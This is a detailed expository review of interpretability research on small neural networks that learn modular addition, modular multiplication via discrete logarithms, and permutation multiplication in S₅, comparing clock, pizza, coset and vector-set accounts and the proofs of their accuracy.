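Shifting the horizontal axis so that the ReLU part, a single hump, is centred at zero makes it easier to see why. The other wave goes up and down twice as fast. If *c* is the correct answer, one of the wave's peaks lines up with the top of the hump, and the area is ⅔. As *c* moves round the circle away from the correct answer, the wave slides under the hump and the area shrinks, eventually becoming negative. For 20 and 45 at frequency 12, the area is about 0.667 for the answer 6, 0.663 for the answer 1, and −0.666 for the answer 38, which is almost opposite 6 on the circle. A layer of ReLU neurons can therefore produce the result of a multiplication without performing one, as long as its neurons'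 phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases were about 0.054 apart on average, which corresponds to roughly 116 rectangles. The rectangle approximation differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

That figure came from trying every input. The researchers also wanted to show that the error was small without doing so, as in the compact proofs for the largest-of-four network. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are, so at any point a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from that point to the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every input. The researchers add an allowance for neurons whose output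 phase is not exactly twice their input phase. The total time is at most proportional to the number of weights, whereas a brute-force check goes through the weights 3,481 times.

The error bounds they obtained were between 48% and 70%. These are much larger than the true error, but ignoring the layer and guessing that every area is zero would give an error of 100%, so the bounds show that the account captures something real. They are loose because the errors from rectangles that are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next partly cancel out, and the researchers knew of no efficient way to account for this.

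The bounds cover only part of what the network does. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and the bounds apply only to the |*x*|/2 term. They also leave out the neurons' weaker frequencies and constant terms, and the path that bypasses the layer. The researchers list a complete bound as future work, so they have not proved how accurate the whole network is.

The pattern is also less regular in other networks. Of 151 networks the researchers trained from different random seeds, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies always matched. In 78 of those, the phase doubling was clear at every frequency, and in 54 the phases were spread roughly evenly. The researchers conclude that most trained networks perform numerical integration. This seems a fair description of the general tendency, though only about half of the 151 networks clearly show the doubling at every frequency.

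For a reader who knows some calculus, this is a real gain in understanding. It replaces a long list of weights with a one-line integral and a rule that relates two phases. The rule also leads to testable predictions. If someone shuffled the output phases among the neurons at one frequency, the areas should no longer follow the cosine, even though every neuron would still carry the same waves. Without this account, it would be hard to explain why the pairing of phases matters.

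### When the wrong formula fits better

Yip and colleagues then compared the pizza formula with the complete logits of their constant-attention network. The clock formula fitted the logits better, although the network could not multiply in its attention heads. The figures below are the share of the variation in logits that each formula explains.

| What the formula has to fit | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
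|---|---|---|
| One circle on its own (Zhong and colleagues) | about 75% | 99% |
| Complete logits (Yip and colleagues) | 98% | 86% |
| Logits from the absolute-value half of ReLU (Yip and colleagues) | 85% | 99% |

The explanation lies in the neurons' weaker frequencies. Across the 151 networks, around 84% of neurons have a second wave at exactly twice their main frequency. The researchers calculate that this wave adds a term proportional to −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits. It helps most where the pizza method fails, as with 20 and 52 at frequency 12, where the pizza's first factor falls to 0.027 but −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) is 0.999. Together, the two effects depend much less on the gap between the numbers than the pizza alone does, so the final logits look like those of a clock.

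Zhong and colleagues had already noticed circles at doubled frequencies, which they called accompanying pizzas, and had worked out that these would compensate for opposite pairs. But removing them left accuracy at 99.7%, so they concluded that the extra circles did little in the finished network. This is true of the network's answers, but accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so it does not measure how much the extra circles changed the logits themselves.

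The clock formula is therefore not a faithful description of this network, even though it fits the complete logits better. The first set of checks would seem to confirm the clock, because a few frequencies account for nearly all the variation in this network's logits and the rest can be removed without much harm. The mistake appears only when someone isolates one circle or one half of ReLU. The 98% would be the more misleading number for an auditor because it is so high.

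Yip and colleagues similarly criticize a formula that Andrey Gromov published in 2023 for networks whose neurons square their inputs. In their view, he showed that each neuron's weights mostly follow a single frequency, which is not enough to establish that the network uses the algorithm he described.

### Approximate remainders

Earlier studies had also left it unclear why transformers used only a handful of frequencies while some simple networks used every available one. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed a more abstract description intended to cover all these networks. They compared the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5,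 it must be 14. To add two numbers, one can therefore add their remainders separately for each divisor, then combine the results.

This works only approximately on a clock of 59 hours, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. In the earlier example, frequency 12 could hardly distinguish the answers 1, 6 and 11, which are five apart. It acts roughly like a remainder after division by 5, or more precisely by 59/12, about 4.9. Frequency 18 does the same for 59/18, about 3.3. Each frequency leaves several candidates, but only one answer fits all the frequencies well. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of *p*, so a much larger clock needs only a few more.

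This explains something that the clock and pizza formulas include without explanation, and it needs no trigonometry. A person who knows it can predict particular mistakes that removing one frequency will cause, such as confusing 6 with 1 or 11 if only frequency 12 remains. But it describes what the frequencies achieve together, which is compatible with several ways of adding *a* and *b* at each frequency, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the clock or the pizza.

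Another finding by McCracken and colleagues does bear on that choice. Across many training settings, the total input to each neuron in the first MLP layer, before ReLU, was best described as one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, with no products of the two. Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons by formulas that include products, but they fitted activations after ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum of two waves produces such products anyway, so a good fit doesn't show that attention had already multiplied the inputs.

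### Whether the clock exists

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) used this finding to argue that ordinary and constant-attention transformers work in essentially the same way. They started from the simple form cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) + cos(*wb* + *φ*₂) for a neuron's input, and proved what shape the inputs to all the neurons at one frequency form together as *a* and *b* take every value.

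If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the shape is a disc, the "pizza", in which each pair of numbers corresponds to the sum of two points on a circle. If the phases vary independently, the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, on which the positions of *a* and *b* remain separate. Adding the coordinates of *a* to those of *b* flattens the torus into the disc. In the clock account, attention has already combined the two numbers into a single angle, so the pairs should form a circle with nothing inside it.

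The most direct evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' own published networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one that was supposed to be a clock, plotted the inputs to its neurons at frequency 21, and found a filled disc nearly identical to the one from a pizza network. They also trained hundreds of new networks. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were equal or close together, which suggests that each neuron's two phases were nearly equal. Networks that received the two representations side by side, without adding them, formed a torus instead. In all the designs, later stages turned the disc or torus into something close to a circle from which the answer could be read. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

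The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion. It rules out the clock because the clock requires products, and the theorem assumes that neurons' inputs contain none. The case against the clock therefore depends on measurements. One of the main measurements has the same limitation, because the researchers assumed the simple form to extract each neuron's phases from noisy activations. This method would have produced the same description for a network that multiplied its inputs.

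Their appendices also contain evidence that ordinary attention does something more. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers combine the simple waves with a term that depends directly on *a* + *b*, as the clock account predicts. The researchers describe attention as a weak source of the multiplication that later layers perform more fully. The two kinds of transformer also differed considerably on Zhong and colleagues' measure of how symmetrically the logits respond to changes in the two numbers. The researchers call this difference small in the text but label it "Very strong difference" in the accompanying table. The measure did not separate every pair of networks, so it does not reliably identify a clock, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the designs are equivalent.

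The training conditions may matter too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a 59-hour clock and trained on 90% of the pairs in small batches. Nanda and colleagues used a 113-hour clock and trained on only 30% of the pairs, all at once. Results from one setting may not carry over to another, since changes in attention strength and width had easily tipped networks from one method to the other in 2023. On present evidence, ordinary transformers on a 59-hour clock probably rely mainly on a disc, with some help from multiplication in their attention heads, but the original 113-hour network may work differently.

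The dispute is also partly about what "clock" means. Nanda and colleagues found the combined angle in the MLP layer's output and said that attention and the MLP layer computed it together. Zhong and colleagues used "clock" for a more specific claim, that attention does the multiplication. A filled disc before ReLU is evidence against that claim, but it is compatible with the earlier formula for the logits, the frequencies and the findings about grokking, because none of these depends on where the multiplication happens.

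Other researchers have continued to build on the older account. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumed an algorithm based on trigonometric identities because its transformer had attention, although the wide network from 2023 had already shown that attention does not guarantee a clock. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) says more cautiously that networks frequently represent the numbers as points on a circle, which both sides accept. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered" and explains it as composing rotations, citing the clock and pizza papers together. These are background statements and do not test the newer claim.

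*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports new measurements from an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Signals inside this network closely follow the trigonometric addition identities, as they did in the original transformer. This extends the formula to a very different kind of network, but the match cannot show that the network multiplies as the clock algorithm does, because constant-attention transformers produce signals of the same form by adding up the areas of rectangles.

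## Modular multiplication and the choice of mathematical vocabulary

Small networks can also learn to multiply on a clock face. On a 7-hour clock, 4 × 5 = 20 is two full turns plus 6, so the answer is 6. At first, these networks looked much harder to describe than networks that add. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Hiroki Furuta and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 97 and examined its embedding, the table that converts each input number into a list of activations. Addition networks use only a few frequencies in this table, but the multiplication network used all of them about equally, with more cosines than sines. A formula that includes every frequency is no shorter than the table it describes.

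In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Huu Danh Nguyen of Stanford University argues that the spectrum looks crowded only because of the order in which researchers listed the numbers. In a different order, four frequencies stand out.

### Turning multiplication into addition

The new order comes from the discrete logarithm. On the 7-hour clock, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. Every number from 1 to 6 appears exactly once before the cycle repeats. The discrete logarithm of a number, to base 3, is how many multiplications by 3 it takes to reach that number from 1.

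| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The logarithms of 4 and 5 are 4 and 5, so the logarithm of their product is 4 + 5 = 9. The cycle has six steps, so 9 is the same as 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. Multiplication on a 7-hour clock is therefore addition on a 6-hour clock, once each number is labeled by its logarithm. Zero needs separate treatment because multiplying by 3 never reaches it, so it has no logarithm.

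A base works only if its powers reach every nonzero number. On the 7-hour clock, 2 fails because its powers are just 1, 2 and 4. Every prime has at least one base that works, and for 113 one of them is 3. Its powers run through all the numbers from 1 to 112, so the logarithms belong on a 112-hour clock. The logarithms don't follow the usual order of the numbers. For the numbers 1 to 7, they are 0, 12, 1, 24, 83, 13 and 8.

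### Four frequencies where there had been fifty-six

Nguyen copied the design and training settings of Nanda and colleagues' addition network and changed only the task, to multiplication modulo 113 with zero excluded. The network memorised its training pairs within about 500 passes, began to generalise between 9,000 and 14,000 passes, and eventually got every pair right. Nguyen then analysed the same trained weights twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them in order of their logarithms.

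| Measurement | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies in the embedding | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| MLP neurons tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency dominates. A frequency stands out if it is more than five times as strong as the median, and a neuron counts as tuned if more than 85% of its energy is at one frequency.

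A classical result in number theory, about Gauss sums, explains why the spectrum looked so uniform with the numbers in their usual order. A sine and cosine pair that is perfectly regular in logarithm order has exactly the same strength at every frequency when the numbers are put back in their usual order. The earlier analysis would therefore show a flat spectrum for a network whose embedding was perfectly regular in logarithm order.

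The surplus of cosines probably has a similar explanation, though Nguyen does not give one. On the 113-hour clock, the logarithms of *a* and 113 − *a* are 56 apart, half of 112. A wave with an even frequency completes a whole number of turns over that distance, so it has the same value at *a* and 113 − *a*. A pattern with this mirror symmetry consists entirely of cosines. The same reasoning applies to 97. If most of a network's waves have even frequencies in logarithm order, cosines will dominate in the usual order.

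The four frequencies in Nguyen's network are 2, 8, 47 and 56. At frequency 56, the wave alternates between 1 and −1 with each step in the logarithm, so it separates numbers with even logarithms, which are the squares modulo 113, from the rest. For example, 2 has logarithm 12 and is the square of 51, which has logarithm 6. Number theorists called these squares quadratic residues long before anyone found this feature in a network, though the term is not an everyday one.

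According to Nguyen, the network scores each possible answer *c* as an addition network would, by adding up

cos(2π*k*(log *a* + log *b* − log *c*)/112)

over the four frequencies *k*. Suppose all four count equally and the inputs are 2 and 3. The correct answer, 6, scores 4. Its neighbour 7 scores only 0.04, because their logarithms are five apart. The closest competitors are 54 and 76, at about 3.13. Their logarithms are two away from that of 6, which means that they equal 6 multiplied or divided by 9.

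Someone who knows this can also predict a mistake. The frequencies 2, 8 and 56 are all even, so they give 6 and 107 (113 − 6) identical scores, and only frequency 47 separates the two. If a researcher removed frequency 47, the network should no longer be able to distinguish any answer from 113 minus that answer, unless weaker frequencies also separate them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* does not report such an experiment or compare the formula with the network's actual logits, so its evidence is weaker than what Nanda and colleagues had for addition.

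### Checks on the result

*The Discrete-Log Clock* is a short workshop paper by a single author, and its detailed results come from one network. Its conclusion also states that ten primes between 59 and 113 all gave sparse spectra, with four to seven key frequencies, and that the mechanism is "universal" across random seeds for the prime 113, where "universal" means about 80% of seeds. The paper gives no data for either statement and does not report how many seeds were tested or what the other 20% learned.

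Other work, some of it older, supports the main idea. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) had already written out weights for a two-layer network without attention that multiplies by adding discrete logarithms. It also found that neurons in trained networks of this kind are periodic when their weights are put in logarithm order. Nguyen cites this work but wrongly says that it analysed the numbers in their usual order. The two results differ in how many frequencies they use. In the handwritten solution, the neurons together use every frequency even in logarithm order, so the crowding there is real, while Nguyen's transformer uses only four.

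Furuta and colleagues took a transformer that had learned addition and froze everything except the embedding, which converts numbers into activations, and the unembedding, which converts activations into answers. Training those two tables on multiplication sped up learning. When they instead froze the embedding from addition and trained the rest, it hindered learning. They suggested that multiplication needs its own representation of numbers but might share an algorithm with addition. Discrete logarithms would explain this, since the frozen part would only have to add angles, wherever the new embedding placed the numbers on the circle.

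The most independent check comes from Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, which appeared two months before Nguyen's paper. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and identified the directions in which their weights moved most during training. Nudging the weights along one of these directions affects some pairs of inputs more than others, and Xu tested whether this pattern was periodic. For the leading direction in multiplication, the strongest frequency accounted for 5.4% of the pattern in the usual order and 32% in logarithm order, which still leaves most of the pattern unexplained. The same relabelling cut the figures for addition to between 20% and 30% of what they had been, so logarithm order does not make just any network look regular.

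None of this shows how the network adds the logarithms. Nguyen assumes that attention and the MLP layer carry out the trigonometric identities of the clock account, but a few frequencies and neatly tuned neurons would fit the disc account equally well. Because relabelling turns multiplication modulo 113 exactly into addition modulo 112, the dispute over how networks do modular addition applies here too.

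### What the reader has to supply

In logarithm order, the multiplication network has as short a description as an addition network, but using that description requires knowing the logarithms. A computer can calculate them from the number 3 and the rule for producing its powers, but a person looking at a plot of activations needs a table of 112 entries, because nobody can see at a glance that 5 has logarithm 83. A reader willing to factorise could manage with the logarithms of the 29 primes below 113 and find the rest by addition, as in log 6 = log 2 + log 3 = 13.

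Even the full table adds far fewer values than it saves. The embedding has 128 activations for each of 112 numbers, or 14,336 values. Writing each activation as a sum of waves in the usual order takes an average and all 56 frequencies, which is again 14,336 values. In logarithm order, it takes an average and four frequencies, or eight values per activation and 1,024 in total, plus the table's 112 entries. The true saving is somewhat smaller because the four frequencies do not capture the embedding perfectly, and Nguyen does not report the size of the error.

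The discrete logarithm allows only 48 of the more than 10¹⁸² possible orderings of 112 numbers, one for each possible base. This restriction matters because a free choice of ordering could make pure noise look like a wave. Changing the base only renames the frequencies. If Nguyen had used base 5, the same four waves would have had frequencies 8, 19, 54 and 56. A reader who memorises "2, 8, 47 and 56" is therefore partly memorising Nguyen's choice of base, although the number of frequencies is a property of the network.

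Someone with only the table can look up logarithms and add them without any idea why this gives the right answer. Working through the 7-hour clock shows them why, and lets them predict that a network without frequency 47 will confuse 6 with 107. The clock example takes six powers of 3 and its lesson carries over to every prime, so the gap in understanding is fairly easy to close for this network. Finding the description is a separate problem. Nguyen and Xu both knew that the task was multiplication, whose structure mathematicians had worked out long before.

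### Splitting the length of an explanation in two

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a formal way to separate what a description costs from what its reader must supply. They treat a network as a diagram of components joined by wires, and an interpretation as a method that assigns each component an explanation in human terms. Their measure of length, in bits, has two parts:

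- The structural cost is the length of the wiring diagram plus the length of a description of each component.
- The interpreter's cost is the length of the method that translates those components into terms the reader understands.

They prove that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than the two description lengths combined. Anyone who has the network and the translation method can produce the explanation, so the explanation contains no more information than those two together. Anyone who has the components and the wiring can rebuild the network. The total is only an upper bound, so reducing it may not shorten the explanation, which may already have been shorter than the bound.

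Breaking a network into simpler parts therefore reduces the total only if it saves more bits in the structure than it adds for the interpreter. The discrete logarithm easily meets this condition if the table is all the reader needs. At 8 bits per value, the rate Gauderis and colleagues use in one of their own examples, the embedding shrinks by about 106,000 bits, and the table takes 896.

But the size of a table is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn what a logarithm is, and Gauderis and colleagues do not measure that difficulty. In their example, a small classifier of animals and colours, the structural cost falls from 2,096 bits to 1,744 as they separate the two tasks. They give no figure for the interpreter's cost and argue only that the final step does not increase it. As a substitute, they propose measuring structure with a code that gives shorter lengths to forms people are likely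 to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks descriptions as readers would, compression is certain to help, but researchers still have to find out how readers would rank them.

The multiplication network also casts doubt on the division between the two costs. Gauderis and colleagues say that the structural cost depends only on the model, but a wave in logarithm order has a short description only in a code that includes logarithms. In a code that favors sparsity but includes only the usual order of the numbers, this embedding would be nearly as complicated as a random table. Prior knowledge therefore affects both costs, because somebody has to choose the code.

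A short description is also not always usable. For a prime hundreds of digits long, "put the numbers in order of their discrete logarithms" is still a short instruction, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate those logarithms on an ordinary computer, and much of modern cryptography relies on this. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that standard measures of description length assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of people.

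### Clocks on which division fails

Discrete logarithms need a prime number of hours, or something close to it, because on other clocks multiplication can lose information. On a 15-hour clock, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so nobody can recover the first number from the answer. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied transformers that multiply on such clocks, mainly a 165-hour clock (3 × 5 × 11).

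They sorted the numbers by the largest factor each shares with the number of hours on the clock. A 6-hour clock has four classes: 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 alone, and 0 alone. In the class of 2 and 4, 4 behaves like 1, since 4 × 2 = 8, which is 2 on this clock, and 4 × 4 = 16, which is 4. Division therefore works within each class, though it fails on the clock as a whole. The 165-hour clock has eight classes, the largest with 80 numbers.

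When Chen and colleagues ordered each class by its own multiplication, the sparse frequencies reappeared. In the class of 80, 8 of the 79 frequencies account for 97.0% of the variation in the embedding, and in the four next largest classes a few frequencies account for at least 94.3%. Scores calculated from those frequencies fit the network's logits less consistently. They explain 99.4% of the variation when the answer belongs to a class of two numbers, but 71.2% when both inputs and the answer belong to the class of 80. The researchers stress that their evidence is correlational, since they did not remove or alter any part of the network. They also trained ten networks on the 113-hour clock and found that about ten dimensions held 95% of the variation in the embedding. Four to seven frequencies would need roughly that many dimensions, so the result gives Nguyen's claim some support.

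How much work the reader has to do again depends on the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues list twelve base numbers for the eight classes, because some classes need two or three. A simpler description takes a number's remainders after division by 3, 5 and 11, and then the logarithm of each nonzero remainder, using base 2 for all three. The number 12, for example, leaves remainders 0, 2 and 1, so it has no logarithm for 3, logarithm 1 for 5 and logarithm 0 for 11. The eight classes are the eight patterns of missing logarithms, and the three logarithm tables have only 16 entries in total. The network may do something similar, since its larger classes reuse frequencies from the smaller ones.

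This approach covers only clocks whose number of hours is not divisible by the square of any prime, which is true of about 61% of whole numbers. A 4-hour clock is excluded. On it, 2 × 2 = 0, so the class containing 2 has no member that acts as 1 does in multiplication. Chen and colleagues leave such cases open.

Other tasks are hard to describe even with a promising vocabulary. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* conjectures that networks can learn a task if relabelling each input, and possibly the result, turns it into addition. Multiplication qualifies because logarithms turn it into addition, and *x*² + *y*² qualifies because it is addition once each input is replaced by its square. Xu's networks did learn *x*² + *y*² modulo 97, but none of the five descriptions Xu tried, including one based on squares, produced a dominant frequency. Combining waves from addition with waves from multiplication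 explained 16% of the pattern, up from 4%. The method may be partly responsible, because it also gave no clear result for subtraction, where the right vocabulary is hardly in doubt. Xu concedes that the analysis of multiplication worked because its algebra was known in advance, and that for language or vision the hard part would be discovering which vocabulary to use.

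## Multiplying permutations, where the description needs group theory

Discrete logarithms relabel numbers so that multiplication on a clock becomes addition. No relabelling can do the same for permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects, because the result of combining permutations can depend on their order, unlike the result of addition. Small networks still learn to combine permutations perfectly, and researchers have published three accounts of how networks of the same design do it. All three rely on group theory, a branch of mathematics that most people never study.

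### Groups, cosets and representations

Suppose five people sit in seats numbered 1 to 5. A permutation is an instruction for rearranging them, such as "seats 1 and 2 swap". There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, counting the one in which nobody moves. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. If seats 1 and 2 swap and then seats 2 and 3 swap, the person from seat 1 ends up in seat 3. In the opposite order, the same person ends up in seat 2.

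The 120 permutations form a group called S₅. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into a member of the set. The result of a longer combination must not depend on how it is bracketed, one member must leave any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member must have one that undoes it. The numbers on a clock form a group under addition, with 0 as the member that changes nothing.

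Of the permutations, 24 leave the person in seat 1 where they are. Carrying out two of these in turn also leaves that person in place, so the 24 form a group inside S₅, or subgroup. Combining all 24 with one fixed permutation gives a coset of the subgroup. If the fixed permutation comes last, every member of the coset sends the person in seat 1 to the same seat, so there are five such cosets, one for each seat. If the fixed permutation comes first, every member of the coset instead brings the same person to seat 1.

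A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. On a clock, the matrix for each number can rotate a plane by that many hours. These rotations are the circles of the clock account, and each frequency has its own representation. For S₅, each permutation can have a 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges a list of five numbers as the permutation rearranges the people. This representation splits into two parts. One acts on lists of five equal numbers, which never change, and the other acts on lists that add up to zero, which still add up to zero after any rearrangement. The second part is four-dimensional, because any four of the numbers determine the fifth. It is called the standard representation, and it is irreducible, meaning that it splits no further.

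The standard representation is easier to picture with fewer people. For three people, it consists of the rotations and reflections that move the corners of an equilateral triangle onto one another. For four, it consists of those that do the same for a tetrahedron. For five, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which nobody can picture.

S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the one-dimensional representations, the sign, is 1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for those made from an odd number. Multiplying the matrices of the standard representation by the sign gives the other four-dimensional representation, sign-standard.

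### Matrices or cosets

The networks have one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron has one list of numbers for the possible first permutations and another for the possible second ones. It adds the numbers for the two permutations being multiplied and applies ReLU. A third list determines how much the neuron's activation contributes to the logit of each possible answer. A complete description of the network therefore takes about 46,000 numbers.

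In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the clock account to groups like this one. They proposed that the network converts both permutations into the matrices of an irreducible representation, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. For the standard representation, an answer's score is the number of people it puts in the right seat, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and an answer that gets two people the wrong way round scores 2.

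In the S₅ network examined most closely, scores from the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. The neurons fell into two groups, 119 for the standard representation and 7 for the sign, with 2 inactive. But the matrices for the separate inputs accounted for 76.7% of the variation in the standard neurons' activations, while the product of those matrices accounted for only 11.3%. Even so, removing the product severely damaged the network's performance. The paper did not explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, a gap the original clock account also left.

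In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the same design but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's input numbers for the 120 permutations often took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. S₅ has 156 subgroups, so they could try all of them for every neuron. For most neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets accounted for nearly all the variation in those numbers.

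One worked example is a neuron that tests whether the combined permutation moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1. Let *k* be the seat to which the first permutation moves that person, and let *j* be the seat whose occupant the second permutation moves to seat 1. The person reaches seat 1 only if *k* equals *j*. The neuron receives 2*k* − 6 from the first permutation and 6 − 2*j* from the second, so its activation is ReLU(2*k* − 2*j*). A neuron in the small network that compares two digits has the same formula.

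If *k* is 4 and *j* is 2, the activation is 4, which rules out any answer that moves seat 5 to seat 1. If *k* is 2 and *j* is 4, the total is negative and the neuron stays at zero even though the seats differ, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The answers to all 25 questions of the form "does the person from this seat end up in that one?" identify the permutation.

Some of the subgroups are much less familiar. The neuron that Stander and colleagues use to illustrate the pattern sorts the permutations into six cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. One way to understand this subgroup is to picture the five people sitting at a round table. They can sit in 12 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections. These arrangements form six pairs, where people who are neighbours in one arrangement are not neighbours in the other. Every permutation of the people rearranges the six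 pairs, and the subgroup consists of the 20 permutations that leave one particular pair in place. A reader who knows the subgroup's name but has no picture like this one can check the cosets without having much idea of what the neuron responds to.

Stander and colleagues rejected the matrix account because, apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. They also argued that the logits would match the matrix scores even if the network instead counted the cosets that an answer shares with the true product. For example, in the case of the standard representation, two permutations share one seat-to-seat coset for each person they put in the same seat, so the number of shared cosets is always the matrix score plus 1. A good fit to the logits therefore cannot show which account is correct.

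### Sets of vectors that the matrices permute

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The networks use small sets of vectors where multiplying any vector in the set by any matrix of the representation gives a vector in the same set. For the standard representation, the smallest such set is the five evenly spaced points, which the matrices rearrange exactly as the permutations rearrange the people.

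A complete circuit has a neuron, or several that add up to one, for every ordered pair of vectors in the set. If *y* is the first permutation and *x* the second, the circuit gives a possible answer *z* the logit

−Σ (**b** · ρ(*z*)**b′**) × ReLU[**b** · ρ(*x*)**a** − **a** · ρ(*y*)**b′**],

where ρ(*x*) is the matrix for *x* and the sum covers every pair of vectors **b** and **b′**. The vector **a** is a direction that all the neurons in the circuit share.

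For the standard representation, the direction **a** places the five points along a line, which gives each seat a number. For the neuron that tests whether seat 5 goes to seat 1, the numbers for seats 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron's activation is seat *j*'s number minus seat *k*'s number, or zero if the difference is negative. The coset account allows every neuron to have its own values, but in the circuit found by Wu and colleagues all 25 neurons use the same five numbers. The weights from the neurons to the answers are also constrained.

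With the weights fixed in this way, algebra gives a simple rule for the logits. Every answer's logit starts at the same total, which is 8 for these seat numbers. The rule then compares the seat each person is in after the first permutation with the seat they would need to be in for the answer to be right. If the needed seat has the larger number attached to it, the logit drops by the difference.

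The correct answer loses nothing, because everyone is already in the seat they need. For a wrong answer, the needed seats are the same five seats in a different order, so the differences add up to zero across the five people. If the five numbers are all different, at least one difference is positive, and the answer loses points. So the circuit is right for every pair of permutations. Wu and colleagues use matrices to prove that the correct answer gets the highest logit for the standard representation and others like it, but the argument about seats requires no group theory.

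Someone who knows the rule and the five numbers can also predict which mistakes a slightly damaged network is most likely to make. With these numbers, an answer that would be right if the people in seats 1 and 2 had swapped between the two permutations gets 6, while one that would be right if the people in seats 1 and 5 had swapped gets 0. The matrix account gives both answers the same score, since each puts two people in the wrong seats. This difference may explain some of the 15% of logit variation that the matrix scores don't explain.

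Wu and colleagues also show that a list of numbers inside a neuron is the projection of such a set of vectors onto a line exactly when it comes from a single irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup. For a single list, their description therefore adds nothing to the two earlier ones combined. The new information is how the three lists in a neuron relate to one another and how the neurons work together.

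This helps to explain a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Across 50 trained networks, the standard representation appeared much more often than sign-standard, even though both have four dimensions and sign-standard performs better for the same total size of weights.

The difference is how many vectors each representation needs. In sign-standard, an odd permutation rearranges the five points and also flips each one to the opposite side of the centre, so the set must contain the five points and their opposites. Covering every ordered pair takes 10² = 100 neurons, compared with 5² = 25 for the standard representation, and the network has only 128. The six-dimensional representation needs at least 20 vectors, or 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

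The number of neurons a representation needs does not fully explain how often networks learn it. One of the five-dimensional representations needs only six vectors, the counterparts of the six pairs of table arrangements, and therefore only 36 neurons. According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, networks learned it about as often as sign-standard, which needs almost three times as many neurons.

### The test on 100 networks

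Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and turned both the coset account and their own into compact proofs of accuracy like those for the largest-of-four networks. Jason Gross, who had led the work on those earlier proofs, advised them. The program for their own account takes the network's weights and a set of labels that assign each neuron a representation and a pair of vectors. It uses the labels to build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.

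The idealised network's lead for the correct answer is the same for every input, so one run is enough to measure it. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones for each of the 14,400 pairs of permutations. If the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must give the correct answer. The work grows with the square of the group's size, rather than the cube as in a brute-force check.

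The brute-force check took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that the networks were practically perfect. The program based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%, but the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The 0.75 seconds excludes the time needed to produce the labels. The researchers ran their labelling procedure several times for each network and kept whichever labels gave the best bound.

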